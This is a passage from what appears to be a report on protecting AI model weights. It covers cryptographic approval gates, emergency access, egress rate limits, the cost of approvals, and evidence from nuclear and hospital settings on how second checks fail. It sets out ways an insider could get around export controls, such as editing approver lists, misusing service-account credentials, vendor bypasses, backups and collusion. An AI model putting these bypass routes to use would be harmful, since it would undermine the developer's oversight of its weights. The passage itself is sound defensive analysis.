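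A program at the second site computes the hash of each file and compares it with the one in the manifest. If 399 files match and one doesn't, the program fetches that file again. If the new copy matches, a disk or network fault probably caused the mismatch, but if the mismatch keeps recurring, security staff need to investigate. RAND includes hashes and digital signatures in a table of controls for model weights because they reveal unauthorised changes. They can't reveal whether someone copied the files on the way, so the files travel encrypted.

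At 08:00, Marek signs a receipt that states the request number, the manifest's hash, the storage location and the time. The first site's HSM waits for this receipt before it checks the approvers' signatures, unwraps the data key and encrypts it again for the second site's HSM. The encrypted key travels over a different network connection from the files. Anyone who had diverted the files before this point would have had 2 terabytes of data they couldn't decrypt. A developer that sends the key before or with the files loses the chance to catch a misdirected transfer while it is still harmless. If Marek hadn't signed by noon, the gate would have cancelled the key release and alerted Ruth.

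The credential expires at 06:00, when the network engineer also switches off the line. The transfer program then tries to read one more file, and the gate raises an alarm if the storage system allows the read. Expiry depends on the storage system's clock, so neither the requester nor the storage administrators should be able to change it. Expiry does not affect the new copy, which goes into the register with its own review date.

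On Wednesday afternoon, a reviewer who took no part in the export compares three logs. The gate's log shows who approved what, the storage log shows which program read which files, and the network log shows how much data was sent. The storage log should list each of the 400 files once, except the one that the program fetched again. The network log should show slightly more than 2 terabytes, and 4 terabytes would suggest a second copy. Different teams should keep the three logs so that no single administrator can alter them all.

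Barrett and colleagues distinguish reviewers who check whether staff follow good practice from those who look for intruders. A teammate has the context to notice a well-disguised action by a colleague, while a central team can connect small oddities across several teams. Neither can stop a copy in progress if the logs arrive late. Kawabata notes that Snowflake's approval history can lag by up to two hours. In that time, a thief could send 900 gigabytes over a 1-gigabit line. Alarms should therefore use storage and network records in real time.

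### An emergency request through the same gate

Three weeks later, at 03:10 on a Saturday, a storage fault destroys the copy at the second site, and its customers lose service. The replacement storage isn't on the list of approved destinations. Jonas, the engineer on call, files an emergency request with the incident number.

For an emergency request, the gate phones everyone on the approvers' on-call rota and immediately notifies the head of security. Any two of them can approve, even if both come from the same group. In return, the request can cover only a model that approvers have already allowed at that site, and only storage that the developer owns.

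One approver signs at 03:18 and another at 03:31. The transfer starts at 03:35 and takes about 4.4 hours, so the files arrive shortly after 08:00. Skipping the second approval would have saved 13 minutes of a recovery that took nearly five hours. For files this large, the transfer usually takes much longer than the approval, which weakens the case for letting one person act alone.

Many organisations accept a much looser emergency path. Barrett and colleagues describe a "breakglass" mechanism that bypasses the authorisation system completely. They would restrict it to the team responsible for keeping the service running, allow it only from a few physically protected rooms, monitor every use and test it regularly. That seems reasonable for a web service. But a bypass that one person can use gives that person standing access to the weights, and monitoring may raise the alarm only after a copy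 has left. Under the NIST guidance in the SL5 draft, organisations should consider the risks of dual authorisation when public safety or the environment needs an immediate response. An outage at an AI company will rarely be that kind of emergency. If a hospital depends on the model, the developer should place a spare copy at an approved site in advance.

A failure of the gate itself is a harder emergency. Barrett and colleagues cite a faulty update that denies everyone access as a reason to have a bypass. With a cryptographic gate, the developer can bypass the software and still require a quorum. The developer can keep the HSM's quorum cards in a safe that takes two people to open, and have three of five cardholders operate the HSM directly. With only a workflow gate, the obvious fallback is an administrator account that can open the storage, and the developer would have to lock that account's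 credentials in the same kind of safe.

Customers of a commercial gate should also find out whether the vendor can bypass it. According to Kawabata, a Snowflake customer whose approvers all become unavailable has to file a formal support ticket. Snowflake's staff can then presumably bypass the rule, so the customer should ask how they verify the identity of the person filing the ticket.

Engineers sometimes have to repair a system by hand because no prepared tool fits the fault. Barrett and colleagues suggest that they do this work through a closely monitored machine with no internet connection. The engineer can reach only the relevant systems, and a colleague approves each command.

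At Google, the team that used emergency access usually reviews it, perhaps by going through the past week's cases at a regular meeting. For weights, someone from outside the team should join the review, since a dishonest engineer's most likely accomplices are his teammates. The review should happen on the next working day, and the reviewers should either properly add the new storage to the approved list or have the copy removed.

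Stopping an export should never need a quorum. Marek, Ruth or the network engineer should be able to cancel a transfer alone, because a mistaken cancellation delays the export by a few hours, but released weights can't be recalled.

### Ways around the gate

A gate controls only the copies that pass through it, and a thief will look for another route. The most direct is to change the gate itself, for example by editing the list of approvers. Changing the gate must therefore require at least as many people as using it, or a thief would need only the smaller number.

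AWS's *Update an approval team* explains that an administrator can propose new members or a different threshold, but the existing team must approve the change within 24 hours. Anyone newly invited must also accept. Until then, the team keeps working under the old rules.

Kawabata tested Snowflake and found that the first policy on an account takes effect without approval, because no policy exists yet to require it. Whoever installs the gate therefore chooses the approvers, so a developer should do the first set-up with witnesses and record a hash of the settings for later comparison. Kawabata also found that Snowflake reassesses waiting requests whenever the policy changes, so anyone reviewing a looser rule should check the queue for requests it might let through.

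The same quorum should cover the gate's signing key, its clock and the HSM's settings. Barrett and colleagues expect the authorisation policy to become one of the most security-sensitive pieces of configuration, and organisations may want to update it separately from the program that reads it. The gate should therefore reject any policy file that lacks the quorum's signatures.

Administrators of the login service can also impersonate approvers by resetting their credentials or redirecting the login process. To prevent this, AWS (2026) began in February to require each approver to enter a six-digit code from an email before a vote counts. The code helps much less if the same administrator can read the approver's email or change the registered address. For locked backup vaults, AWS also advises customers to manage the approval team in a separate organisation, its term for a group of accounts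 under common management. An attacker who takes over the main organisation then doesn't automatically control the approvers.

Backups, which RAND recommends making regularly, create copies that the gate may not cover. AWS's locked vaults require the approval team's agreement before someone can reach a backup from a different account, and AWS logs the requests and approvals. But approval gives the requesting account access to the whole vault, not just one file. A developer that uses this service should therefore keep weights in a vault that holds nothing else, and make revoking access afterwards part of the procedure. It should also keep the backup of the wrapping key away from the backup of the files, since a thief who gets both can decrypt the weights.

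Service accounts need standing access because servers have to load the weights without waiting for approval. An employee who can run her own code under such an account, or copy its password file, can bypass the gate. Google's system of running only reviewed code addresses the first route. To address the second, the developer can tie the account's identity to particular machines, so that a stolen password file doesn't work elsewhere. An HSM that releases the data key only to attested machines adds a further check.

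### Egress limits as the backstop

If all of these controls fail, the thief still has to get the files out of the building, and an egress limit slows this down. Sending S bytes at R bits per second takes 8S/R seconds, so two terabytes take about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second and 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second. The last column assumes that the thief first shrinks the files by quantising the model to a quarter of its size.

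| Rate at which data can leave | Full model, 2 TB | Compressed copy, 0.5 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |

Anthropic announced what it called preliminary controls of this kind when it launched Claude Opus 4 in 2025. If unusual traffic suggests a theft, its security systems can block the traffic. The announcement doesn't give a rate, but the company expects to lower the limits until even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very hard to finish stealing the weights before someone noticed. Anthropic says introducing the limits forced it to work out how data leaves its systems, which improved its ability to detect attacks. Other developers would probably find the same, since a company can't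 set a limit without knowing its normal traffic.

Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if detection fails. A software limit is only as secure as the controls on who can change it. If the approval gate can raise the limit, an attacker who takes over the gate can raise it too. This is one reason to have a different team run the network, and to move the largest exports by encrypted drive.

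The rate limit should depend on how quickly the developer can notice and stop a slow leak. If that takes seven days, keeping a thief from getting the whole 0.5-terabyte copy means holding the rate below 4 trillion bits divided by 604,800 seconds, or about 6.6 megabits per second. The limit also has to apply to all exits combined. If ten sites hold the same model and each allows 10 megabits per second, a thief who controls all ten can take a different tenth from each and have the full model in about 11 hours.

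A busy service may need more than that for its customers. If it produces 500,000 tokens a second at about four bytes each, the text alone takes up 16 megabits per second, and formatting adds more. Thiergart and colleagues state that their limit assumes weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and that a developer needs other controls where this isn't true. They suggest reducing the traffic, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before sending an answer, or by moving programs that need a lot of data inside the protected network. Even so, tight limits will suit training clusters and internal research better than popular public services.

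A network limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive. The SL5 draft therefore requires at least two authorised people to be present at all times in the areas that hold the protected network, much like the Air Force's no-lone zones.

Planned exports create their own gap in the limit because the line can stay open longer than the transfer needs. The line for request 2117 was open for eight hours, long enough to send 3.6 terabytes, but the approved transfer needed only 2. A thief who had taken over the transfer program could have used the remaining time to send most of another model. The request already includes the size of the export, so the network equipment can cut the line after 2.1 terabytes, even if time remains.

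## What approval costs in time and attention

An approval rule takes up a developer's time in four ways. Requesters wait for an answer, approvers interrupt other work to give one, some jobs stall overnight because nobody is awake to approve them, and the developer has to build and maintain the approval system. These problems have different remedies, so it helps to estimate them separately.

### Thirty requests a day

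Suppose a developer receives 30 requests each working day to read or copy weights. Each request takes five minutes of one approver's time and keeps the requester waiting for 20 minutes. Approvers then spend 2.5 hours a day on requests, and requesters wait for a combined 10 hours. The 10 hours are an upper limit on lost work, since many requesters will do something else while they wait.

Suppose 20 of the 30 daily requests are repeated copies to machines on an approved list. If two people approve those copies once, as a class, only 10 requests a day need individual attention.

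| Daily cost | All 30 reviewed one by one | 10 left after class approval |
|---|---|---|
| Approver's time, 5 minutes each | 2.5 hours | 50 minutes |
| Approver's time to refocus, 10 minutes each | 5 hours | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Requesters' waiting, 20 minutes each | up to 10 hours | up to 3.3 hours |

If a request needs two approvers besides the requester, the figures in the first two rows double. Maintaining the class approval also takes time, and four hours a month would add about 11 minutes per working day.

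The 10 minutes for refocusing is a guess, but if it is roughly right, approvers lose twice as much time to interruptions as they spend on approvals. An approver could avoid most interruptions by handling requests together at 10:00, 13:00 and 16:00. A request filed at a random moment between those times would wait 90 minutes on average.

Putting more approvers on duty would barely shorten the wait. In the simplest queueing model, with one approver on duty, a request waits behind earlier ones for an average of

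s × ρ / (1 − ρ),

where s is the average time a request takes and ρ is the share of the day the approver spends on requests. With 30 requests in an eight-hour day, ρ is 150/480, or 0.31, and the queue adds about 2.3 minutes. Most of the 20 minutes therefore goes on getting the approver's attention, which a louder alert would improve more than a second person on duty. The queue matters at higher volumes. With 80 requests a day, ρ is 0.83 and the queue alone adds 25 minutes.

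Requests filed outside working hours can wait far longer. If approvers review requests only on weekdays from 09:00, a request filed at 18:00 can wait 15 hours, or 63 if it is filed on a Friday. The cost of the delay depends mostly on how much hardware sits idle. If a stalled job holds up 10,000 accelerators that cost $2 an hour each, the developer loses $20,000 an hour, or $300,000 overnight. Paying two approvers $300 each to be on call every night of the year would cost $219,000, less than the loss from one overnight stall.

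Engineers urgently need a checkpoint after a training run fails, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* describes a checkpoint as a portable copy of the model. A class approval can cover restarting the run from the same storage on the same machines, so only a restart from different storage or on different machines has to wait for a person to approve it.

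Maintaining the gate may take more time than the approvals. If three engineers maintain it and each works 1,800 hours a year, that is 5,400 hours, while the left-hand column of the table adds up to 4,375 hours over 250 working days. The total is about 9,800 hours, or 0.6% of the working time of the hypothetical 900-person developer. Class approval would save about 2,900 of those hours.

### What organisations have measured

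No AI developer appears to have published how many requests for weight access it handles, how long approval takes or how much work is delayed. There also seem to be no public measurements for just-in-time access or commercial multi-party approval products. The closest evidence comes from code review, which probably takes longer than a well-run approval process would, because a code reviewer may have to read hundreds of lines and ask for corrections, while an approver checks a handful of fields.

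*Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022) compared review records from two tools, Gerrit and Phabricator. The median wait for a first response was four hours on Gerrit and five on Phabricator. The median time to acceptance was 42 hours on Gerrit and 16 on Phabricator, and the median time to merging was 49 and 52 hours. On Phabricator, much of the delay apparently came after a reviewer had accepted the change. An approval gate can avoid that delay by starting the copy when the last approval arrives, so the time to first response is the better guide to how long a weight request would wait. If each of the 30 daily requests waited four hours instead of the assumed 20 minutes, the combined wait would be 120 hours a day instead of 10.

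Surveys give a rough idea of how much time reviewers spend on code review. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) reports a median of about three hours a week among 100 respondents, with the middle half between two and six. In *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025), 84% of the research software engineers surveyed spent up to five hours a week. Both figures are self-reported. *Learning to Boost the Efficiency of Modern Code Review* (2021) gives 5.2 to 10 hours a week for three projects at a German company, or 13% to 25% of developers' time. That estimate is based partly on how long tasks stayed in the review stage, so it may include some waiting time.

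In the hypothetical case, five approvers would each spend 2.5 hours a week on approvals, or 12.5 hours in total. That would nearly double the review time of someone who already spends three hours a week reviewing code. Class approval would reduce each approver's time to 50 minutes a week.

The most detailed records come from a mid-sized software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of using AI tools to double the number of code changes merged per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 changes there from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared how each developer's monthly output changed after starting to use AI with how output changed for colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. This design measures the effect of AI on output, so it can't show how much code review reduces output,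 but the records do show what happened when requests exceeded the review system's capacity.

The number of changes grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, which doubled the load on each reviewer. The share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The 90th-percentile time from first commit to completion, which one change in ten exceeded, peaked near 66 hours and fell in early 2026. He and colleagues attribute the recovery to the company letting more changes skip human review, partly through automatic approval. For changes on which a human wrote comments, the same measure peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the rise. These times include some coding time, and this part of the study is observational.

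The company may have lost little by doing this, since engineers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterward. That measure misses many defects, however. An AI developer can't treat weight exports the same way, because it can reverse a bad code change but not a theft. If its approvers fall behind, it has to reduce the number of requests or add approvers, and it should do so early, since a high volume of requests also makes approvers careless.

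AI developers' public code shows a similar drift. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 open-source repositories from 224 organisations. About 80% of changes with no trace of AI received a formal review from a human other than the author. The rate for changes with traces of AI was a median of 8.1 percentage points lower, though that gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many AI agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to under 30%. Public repositories are only a rough guide to a company's internal code, but class approval depends on code review, so a developer should measure its own review rate before relying on class approval.

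### Anthropic's prototype environments

Anthropic has come closest to testing how strict weight security affects research. Its *Previous goals* records several possible "moonshot" security projects that the company listed in February 2026. One was a mock secure research environment, which would run a very small version of the company's main workflows under extreme security to learn the effect on productivity. It would have isolated networks, limited remote connections and matching physical controls. By April the company had begun the project, and it promised an inventory of the components needed and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines by 15 May.

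On 5 May Anthropic moved the deadline to 30 September so that the people involved could work on a long list of more ordinary security improvements. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* records that initial discussions had left the company "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within the one to two years in which it thinks powerful AI may arrive. The company said the first phase of the project would give it a more confident view of whether isolated networks are feasible.

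The update of 19 October 2026 reports that Anthropic built the prototype and spent most of its effort running workloads in it to test how much productivity would be lost. It gave other work priority over the physical controls. The company also listed the controls it would need, has begun putting them into production, and plans to run inference systems in isolated environments soon.

The update gives no figures for lost productivity. The public Roadmap omits some material that Anthropic shares with its full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the figures may exist in private. The update also doesn't say whether the company still holds the doubt it expressed in May. Anthropic plans to start with inference, which suggests that it finds isolation easier for servers that run a finished model than for researchers, who constantly change their software. Even if Anthropic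 published its results, they would overstate how much productivity a two-person rule alone takes away, because the prototype also tests isolated networks and much else.

### Whether a developer in a race can afford it

Those who think securing model weights within a year is practical can point to RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), which sets out 262 controls that RAND designed to be implemented in six to 12 months. Anthropic's 2025 report described a second person authorising access to weights, and the company has kept releasing models since. The invented case also supports this view, because the developer would lose about two days a year if the whole 0.6% slowed research in proportion.

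The opposing view is that such arithmetic misses work that never gets done. A researcher who could have tried an idea on the raw weights in an afternoon may choose a different question to avoid filing a request, and no log will record the skipped experiment. Delays can also hold up a job that everyone else is waiting for. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish (2024) guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget. He warned that companies that spent this much would fall behind those that didn't, and concluded that governments would have to step in. He said the estimate was not well calibrated, and he made it before anyone had drafted a standard for SL5.

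Attitudes inside the companies have probably mattered too. According to a report described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, former insiders blamed poor controls at many leading AI developers on a culture that favoured speed over security. This suggests that staff expected security to slow them down, though it doesn't show that they were right. Thiergart and colleagues, who want the strictest controls, also say that AI development needs security standards optimised for productivity.

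Much of the disagreement comes from the two sides estimating the burden of different measures. Ladish himself thought companies' existing incentives might be enough to reach SL3, and perhaps SL4 for some. A second approver for exports affects the few people who move weights. Isolated networks and a ban on interactive coding near the weights change daily work for everyone who trains or studies a model. The worry that these measures would slow work is reasonable, and nobody has published numbers to settle it. If all of a developer's researchers read raw weights daily, even the approval rule would be burdensome until the developer gave them other tools.

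Theft also weakens the race argument. A developer that saves a week by skipping approvals and then has its model stolen gives a rival the results of months of training.

### Lowering the cost and keeping the second approver

The easiest improvement is to file requests early. In the earlier example, approval didn't delay Ines's export because she filed her request 12 hours before the transfer. Most exports to partners and new data centres are planned days ahead, so the gate can prompt requesters for a start time and remind them to file the day before.

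When a request needs two approvers, it should go to both at the same time. If each takes 20 minutes on average to respond, and their response times vary independently as the queueing model assumes, getting both approvals takes an average of 30 minutes, compared with 40 if the approvers are asked in turn.

Software can also shorten the approver's five minutes. *DeputyDev* (2025) reports that when one company tested an AI assistant for code reviewers, average review time fell by 16.7% and time per line by 36.7%. It attributes part of the difference to the fixed time each review takes, which is a larger share of the total for small changes. A weight request is small, so the approver spends nearly all of the time on fixed steps, such as opening the ticket, finding the owner of the storage account and checking the destination's egress limit. The gate can fetch those records from the company's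 inventory and show them beside the request, while the approver still makes the judgement and any phone call. *DeputyDev*'s figures don't show whether reviewers caught as many faults, so a developer that adds such a tool should check that approvers still refuse bad requests.

*A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) reports studies linking faster reviews to short queues, small changes and experienced, active reviewers. For weights, this favours a small rota of frequent approvers over a long list of people who each approve twice a year. Each rota needs one person on duty with time set aside, so that requests go to someone who expects them. He et al. recommend planning review capacity as carefully as coding capacity, and deciding in advance which changes can be merged without human review.

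Reducing the need for approval requests saves the most time and attention. Anthropic's February list of candidate projects included a pilot in which all interaction with its models, including internal research and training, would go through interfaces that give no direct access to the raw weights. The company chose two other projects in April. Such a system would take a long time to build, but a developer can start by removing the need for the most common kind of request in its log.

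The gate's log already records the times of each request, first response and approval, so a developer can use it to measure delays. The developer should report the 90th-percentile wait as well as the median, because the median can be 15 minutes even when one request in ten waits all night. It should also ask researchers every few months which experiments they dropped to avoid requesting approval.

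## How second approvals fail, and how to test them

An approver who agrees to everything burdens a developer almost as much as one who reads every request, because requesters still wait and the approval system still needs maintenance. In both cases, the log lists two approvals for each export. Hospitals have probably studied this problem more than anyone else, since many require a second nurse to check a medicine before the patient gets it. The best-documented single failure happened in the U.S. Air Force.

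### Approving without reading

On 30 August 2007 a B-52 bomber carried six nuclear warheads from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, and nobody involved knew they were on board. The crew was supposed to move two racks of six cruise missiles each, all with their warheads removed. In its *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), the Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, traces the mistake to a change of plan. A maintenance squadron had swapped one rack for another, but the documents that crews used for their daily work still listed the original pair, one of which still had its warheads.

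Four groups had to check the payload: the crew that opened the storage facility, the crew that towed the missiles, the crew chief at the aircraft, and the aircrew. None did so properly. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*, the aircrew inspected only one rack, the one without nuclear warheads. The missiles then sat at Barksdale for nine hours until that base's towing crew followed the procedure and found the warheads.

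If each of the four groups had independently caught 70% of such mistakes, all four would have missed the same mistake only 0.8% of the time. A single incident can't prove that the checks failed for a common reason, but the Board's discussions with other crews suggest that they did. Crews were confused about the rules, and some did not think "verify" required them to look at the payload.

An approval button has the same ambiguity if nobody has defined what the approver must check before pressing it. The clearest sign of this failure is approvals that arrive seconds after the approver opens the request. The gate can reduce the ambiguity by requiring information that the approver can get only by doing the check. In the earlier example, Ruth could type in the key fingerprint that Marek read to her over the phone, and the gate could compare it with the one in the request.

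### Relying on the other approver

Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients in a children's hospital. Observers recorded whether and how a second nurse checked each dose. The second nurse worked without hints in an independent check, while in a "primed" check the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as what the dose should be. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

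Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did primed checks on 92.5% of these and independent checks on only 1% (36 doses). The other 6.5% had an incomplete check or none. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the uncertainty range was 35% lower to 21% higher, so the study found no clear benefit. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average.

The underlying problem with second approvals is what Scott Sagan (2004) calls social shirking, in which people become less careful because they believe someone else will make up for it. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, he warned against the urge to add guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001, arguing that more guards can leave a site less secure. Shirking was one of his three reasons.

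Suppose one approver working alone catches 70% of bad requests and misses 30%. If two approvers work independently and both must approve, together they miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If each relies on the other and catches only 40%, they miss 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, which is worse than one approver alone. Two equally careful approvers do better than one only if each catches more than about 45%. If only the second approver relies on the other and catches 40%, they miss 0.3 × 0.6, or 18%, which is still better than one approver alone.

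Sagan's conclusion depends on how much each guard's performance falls as guards are added. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), Matthew Bunn replied that no public data showed the size of this effect. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective, and every added guard lowers each guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn thought a proportional drop was more plausible, and tried multiplying each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for every added guard. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

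| Guards | 15 points lost per added guard | Multiplied by 0.85 | Multiplied by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A second guard helps under all three assumptions, including Sagan's own. The results differ most for the fourth, fifth and sixth guards. A developer that applies the same reasoning to approvers has a fairly strong case for requiring two and a weak one for requiring five. But the figures don't rule out the steeper fall from 70% to 40%, and only a test can show whether it has occurred in a particular group of approvers.

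### Whether independent checks solve it

The usual response to Sagan's point about shirking is to have each approver examine the request alone and record an answer before seeing the other's. An approver who can't see a colleague's vote has less reason to rely on it, and the developer can later see what each approver missed.

Hospital evidence doesn't settle this, because thirty-six independent checks are too few to show whether independent checking works. The small number does suggest that requiring a second check doesn't make that check independent.

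*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies and rated three as good. One of the three found significantly fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association, and one reported only how often nurses did the checks. Across the review, nurses did between 52% and 97% of the required double-checks. Koyama and colleagues concluded that the evidence was insufficient. Westbrook also co-wrote this review, so the two papers are not fully independent.

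The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) disagreed in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. It considered the results favourable in both of the good studies that measured errors, and pointed out that both described their checks as independent. In one, a randomised trial in a simulated setting, a double-check was better than a single check at catching a wrong vial and, by a smaller margin, a wrong dose for the patient's weight. ISMP recommends a few independent checks at the riskiest points, because nurses with too many checks lack the time to do them properly.

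Westbrook and colleagues' figures for optional checks give that advice some support. Policy left the choice to the nurse for 1,577 doses, and nurses asked for a second check on 26% of them. The odds of an error were 29% lower for the doses that were checked, a statistically significant difference. Perhaps a nurse who asks for a check has a doubt in mind and explains it. The difference may also arise because more careful nurses ask more often, which an observational study can't fully rule out.

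*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, gives some evidence against selective checking. Units that double-checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting five or more errors a year, compared with units that double-checked every drug. But units that double-checked no drugs did not differ significantly from those that double-checked every drug, which is hard to explain if the checks prevented errors. The units also counted their own errors, so those that looked hardest may have reported the most.

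Software can enforce independence more easily than staff on a busy ward can, because the gate can hide the first vote until the second approver has answered. But the hospital figures probably make an approval gate look more effective than it would be, because wrong doses are accidental, whereas a thief will write a request that looks ordinary to the approver. The case for separate, recorded votes therefore rests mostly on reasoning and one good trial. Still, they take little effort to add, and a developer can't measure how well either approver performs without them.

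### Deferring to seniority and trusting the requester

In a simulated trial that ISMP describes, some less experienced nurses correctly suspected an error, but a more experienced second nurse talked them out of acting on it. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also cites evidence that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior's preparation. If people approving requests to copy or export weights deferred to rank in the same way, they would refuse senior requesters less often. A developer can check its approval log for this pattern, or file the same faulty request under a junior and a senior employee's name, with both employees' consent. If approvers stop the junior's request and pass the senior's, an attacker who has stolen a director's login would probably get approval too.

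An approver can also follow every rule and still approve a theft because the request is false. The Minot crews show how this happens, although nobody deceived them. Their work documents were out of date and gave them no reason to look harder. An approver who compares a well-written request only with the requester's own ticket is in the same position. Approvers have this problem if they catch typing errors and missing fields but miss planted requests whose descriptions are consistent but false. They need to check requests as Ruth did, against sources that the requester can't change.

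### Weaknesses that two approvers share

Another of Sagan's three reasons is common-mode errors, faults that disable every component at once. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces his example of airliner engines. An extra engine can keep the aircraft flying if the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy them. Boeing used this kind of calculation when it chose two engines for the 777.

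For two approvers, the shared component might be a record that both consult. Suppose each approver misses 30% of the requests that should be refused, and half of those misses come from false entries in the company inventory. The false entries get 15% of the bad requests past both approvers. Both also miss about 3% for unrelated reasons, so about 18% get through, rather than the 9% expected if their misses were independent. Adding a third approver who uses the same inventory lowers the rate only to about 15.5%.

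Having two approvers vote on the same planted requests can show whether their errors are independent. If each misses 15 out of 50, independent approvers should have about four or five misses in common. If they have 12 in common, they probably share a source of information, a habit or a misunderstanding of the rules. Some approval systems close a request at the first refusal, so the test has to keep each request open until both approvers have voted.

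In Sagan's guard example, the common-mode error is a guard who works for the attacker, and each added guard increases the chance of having one. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan) describes a computer simulation built from Sagan's assumptions. When the number of guards grew faster than the organisation's ability to supervise them, security improved for a while, then fell before reaching its target. The simulation doesn't show that the assumptions are true, but it gives developers a reason to add approvers only as fast as they can train and review them.

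Sagan's third reason is overcompensation, or taking more risk because a safeguard exists. He blames it for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Managers at the company that made the booster rockets wanted to delay the launch because cold could stiffen a rubber seal, but changed their minds after being reminded of the backup seal, which the cold also affected. Other scholars explain the decision differently, and in Ghaffarzadegan's simulation overcompensation alone did not reduce security. A developer can still easily check for it by tracking the number of copies in the weights register and the number of approved destinations. If either climbs after the gate is introduced, staff may be treating approval as a reason to export more.

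### Collusion

Bunn and Sagan state in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* that insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. This supports having a second approver, but it doesn't show how often two insiders worked together, which a two-person rule can't stop.

Vetting approvers helps only up to a point. Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that it is a common mistake to assume background checks solve the insider problem. Bunn notes that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule, which forces a conspirator to recruit two colleagues, either of whom could report him. A developer could also require three people for the few exports that would hurt it most.

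Collusion leaves less evidence than the other failures because a theft approved by a colluding colleague looks like a legitimate export. The main statistical sign is an approver who handles far more of a colleague's requests than the rota would explain. But this only reveals repeated collusion, and a thief needs only one approval. A confidential way for staff to report suspicious approaches, without going through their own manager, may be more useful than any statistic.

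### Shortcuts and emergencies that become routine

According to the Defense Science Board, Minot and other B-52 bases had shortened the procedure over several years. The first check of the storage facility should take about 45 minutes and finish before any other work begins, but crews had started attaching the tow vehicle during the check. They had once marked harmless missiles with placards on several sides and orange cones, but by 2007 they accepted a single sheet of paper. The Air Force had also stopped requiring crews to check serial numbers and sign for bomber weapons each time they changed hands, although it kept the practice for the warheads of land-based missiles. Nobody above the bases had properly reviewed these changes, and inspections missed them.

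The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls the general pattern "the normalization of deviance", though Sagan disputes her account of Challenger. Emergency access to weights seems prone to it because it is faster than normal approval and each use looks justified at the time. Minot is only an analogy, since no AI developer appears to have published how often its staff use emergency access.

Checks may also be worse in emergencies. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors in ordering or preparing a drug were still correctable when a second nurse checked it, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses had checked the step that contained the error and missed it. The review after an emergency export should therefore repeat the approvers' checks from the start.

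### Planted bad requests

A planted request deliberately breaks a rule, and the gate marks it so that approving it releases nothing. It is the most direct test because the developer knows the request should be refused. Staff should know that such tests happen but not when. Two people should register each test beforehand in a sealed list. Otherwise, a thief who is caught could claim that his request was a test.

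Hospitals run similar exercises. *Opioid Room of Horrors* describes a simulation in which staff gave a drug in a scenario containing eight deliberate mistakes. They found or avoided a median of six. Almost everyone drew up the right volume, but only 55% noticed that the drug was the wrong strength or form, and the same share noticed a recorded allergy. The median participant completed one of the seven steps of the double-check. Planted requests should likewise contain different faults, including a wrong checkpoint, an unfamiliar destination, an excessive time limit and a purpose that doesn't match the ticket, because an approver may be very good at catching one kind and very bad at catching another.

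A few tests provide little evidence that an approver is reliable. An approver who catches 70% of bad requests has a 17% chance of catching five in a row. If a developer plants 24 bad requests in a year and approvers refuse them all, the true miss rate could still be as high as 12%, at 95% confidence. When approvers miss none, dividing three by the number of tests gives a quick, slightly high estimate of that upper limit.

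When both approvers pass a planted request, the developer should find out what each of them looked at. If approvers individually catch fewer than about 45% of planted requests, the earlier arithmetic suggests that one careful approver would do better than the pair, and the developer should fix the process before adding people. It should not punish approvers who miss a planted request, because they would learn to refuse anything unusual. Zhao and colleagues found that training with feedback improved nurses' compliance in some studies, though only four of the 14 studies they reviewed tested ways to improve it.

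### Reading the log

The gate's own records supply four more measures. The thresholds in the table are judgements rather than findings.

| Measure | Result that should cause worry | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
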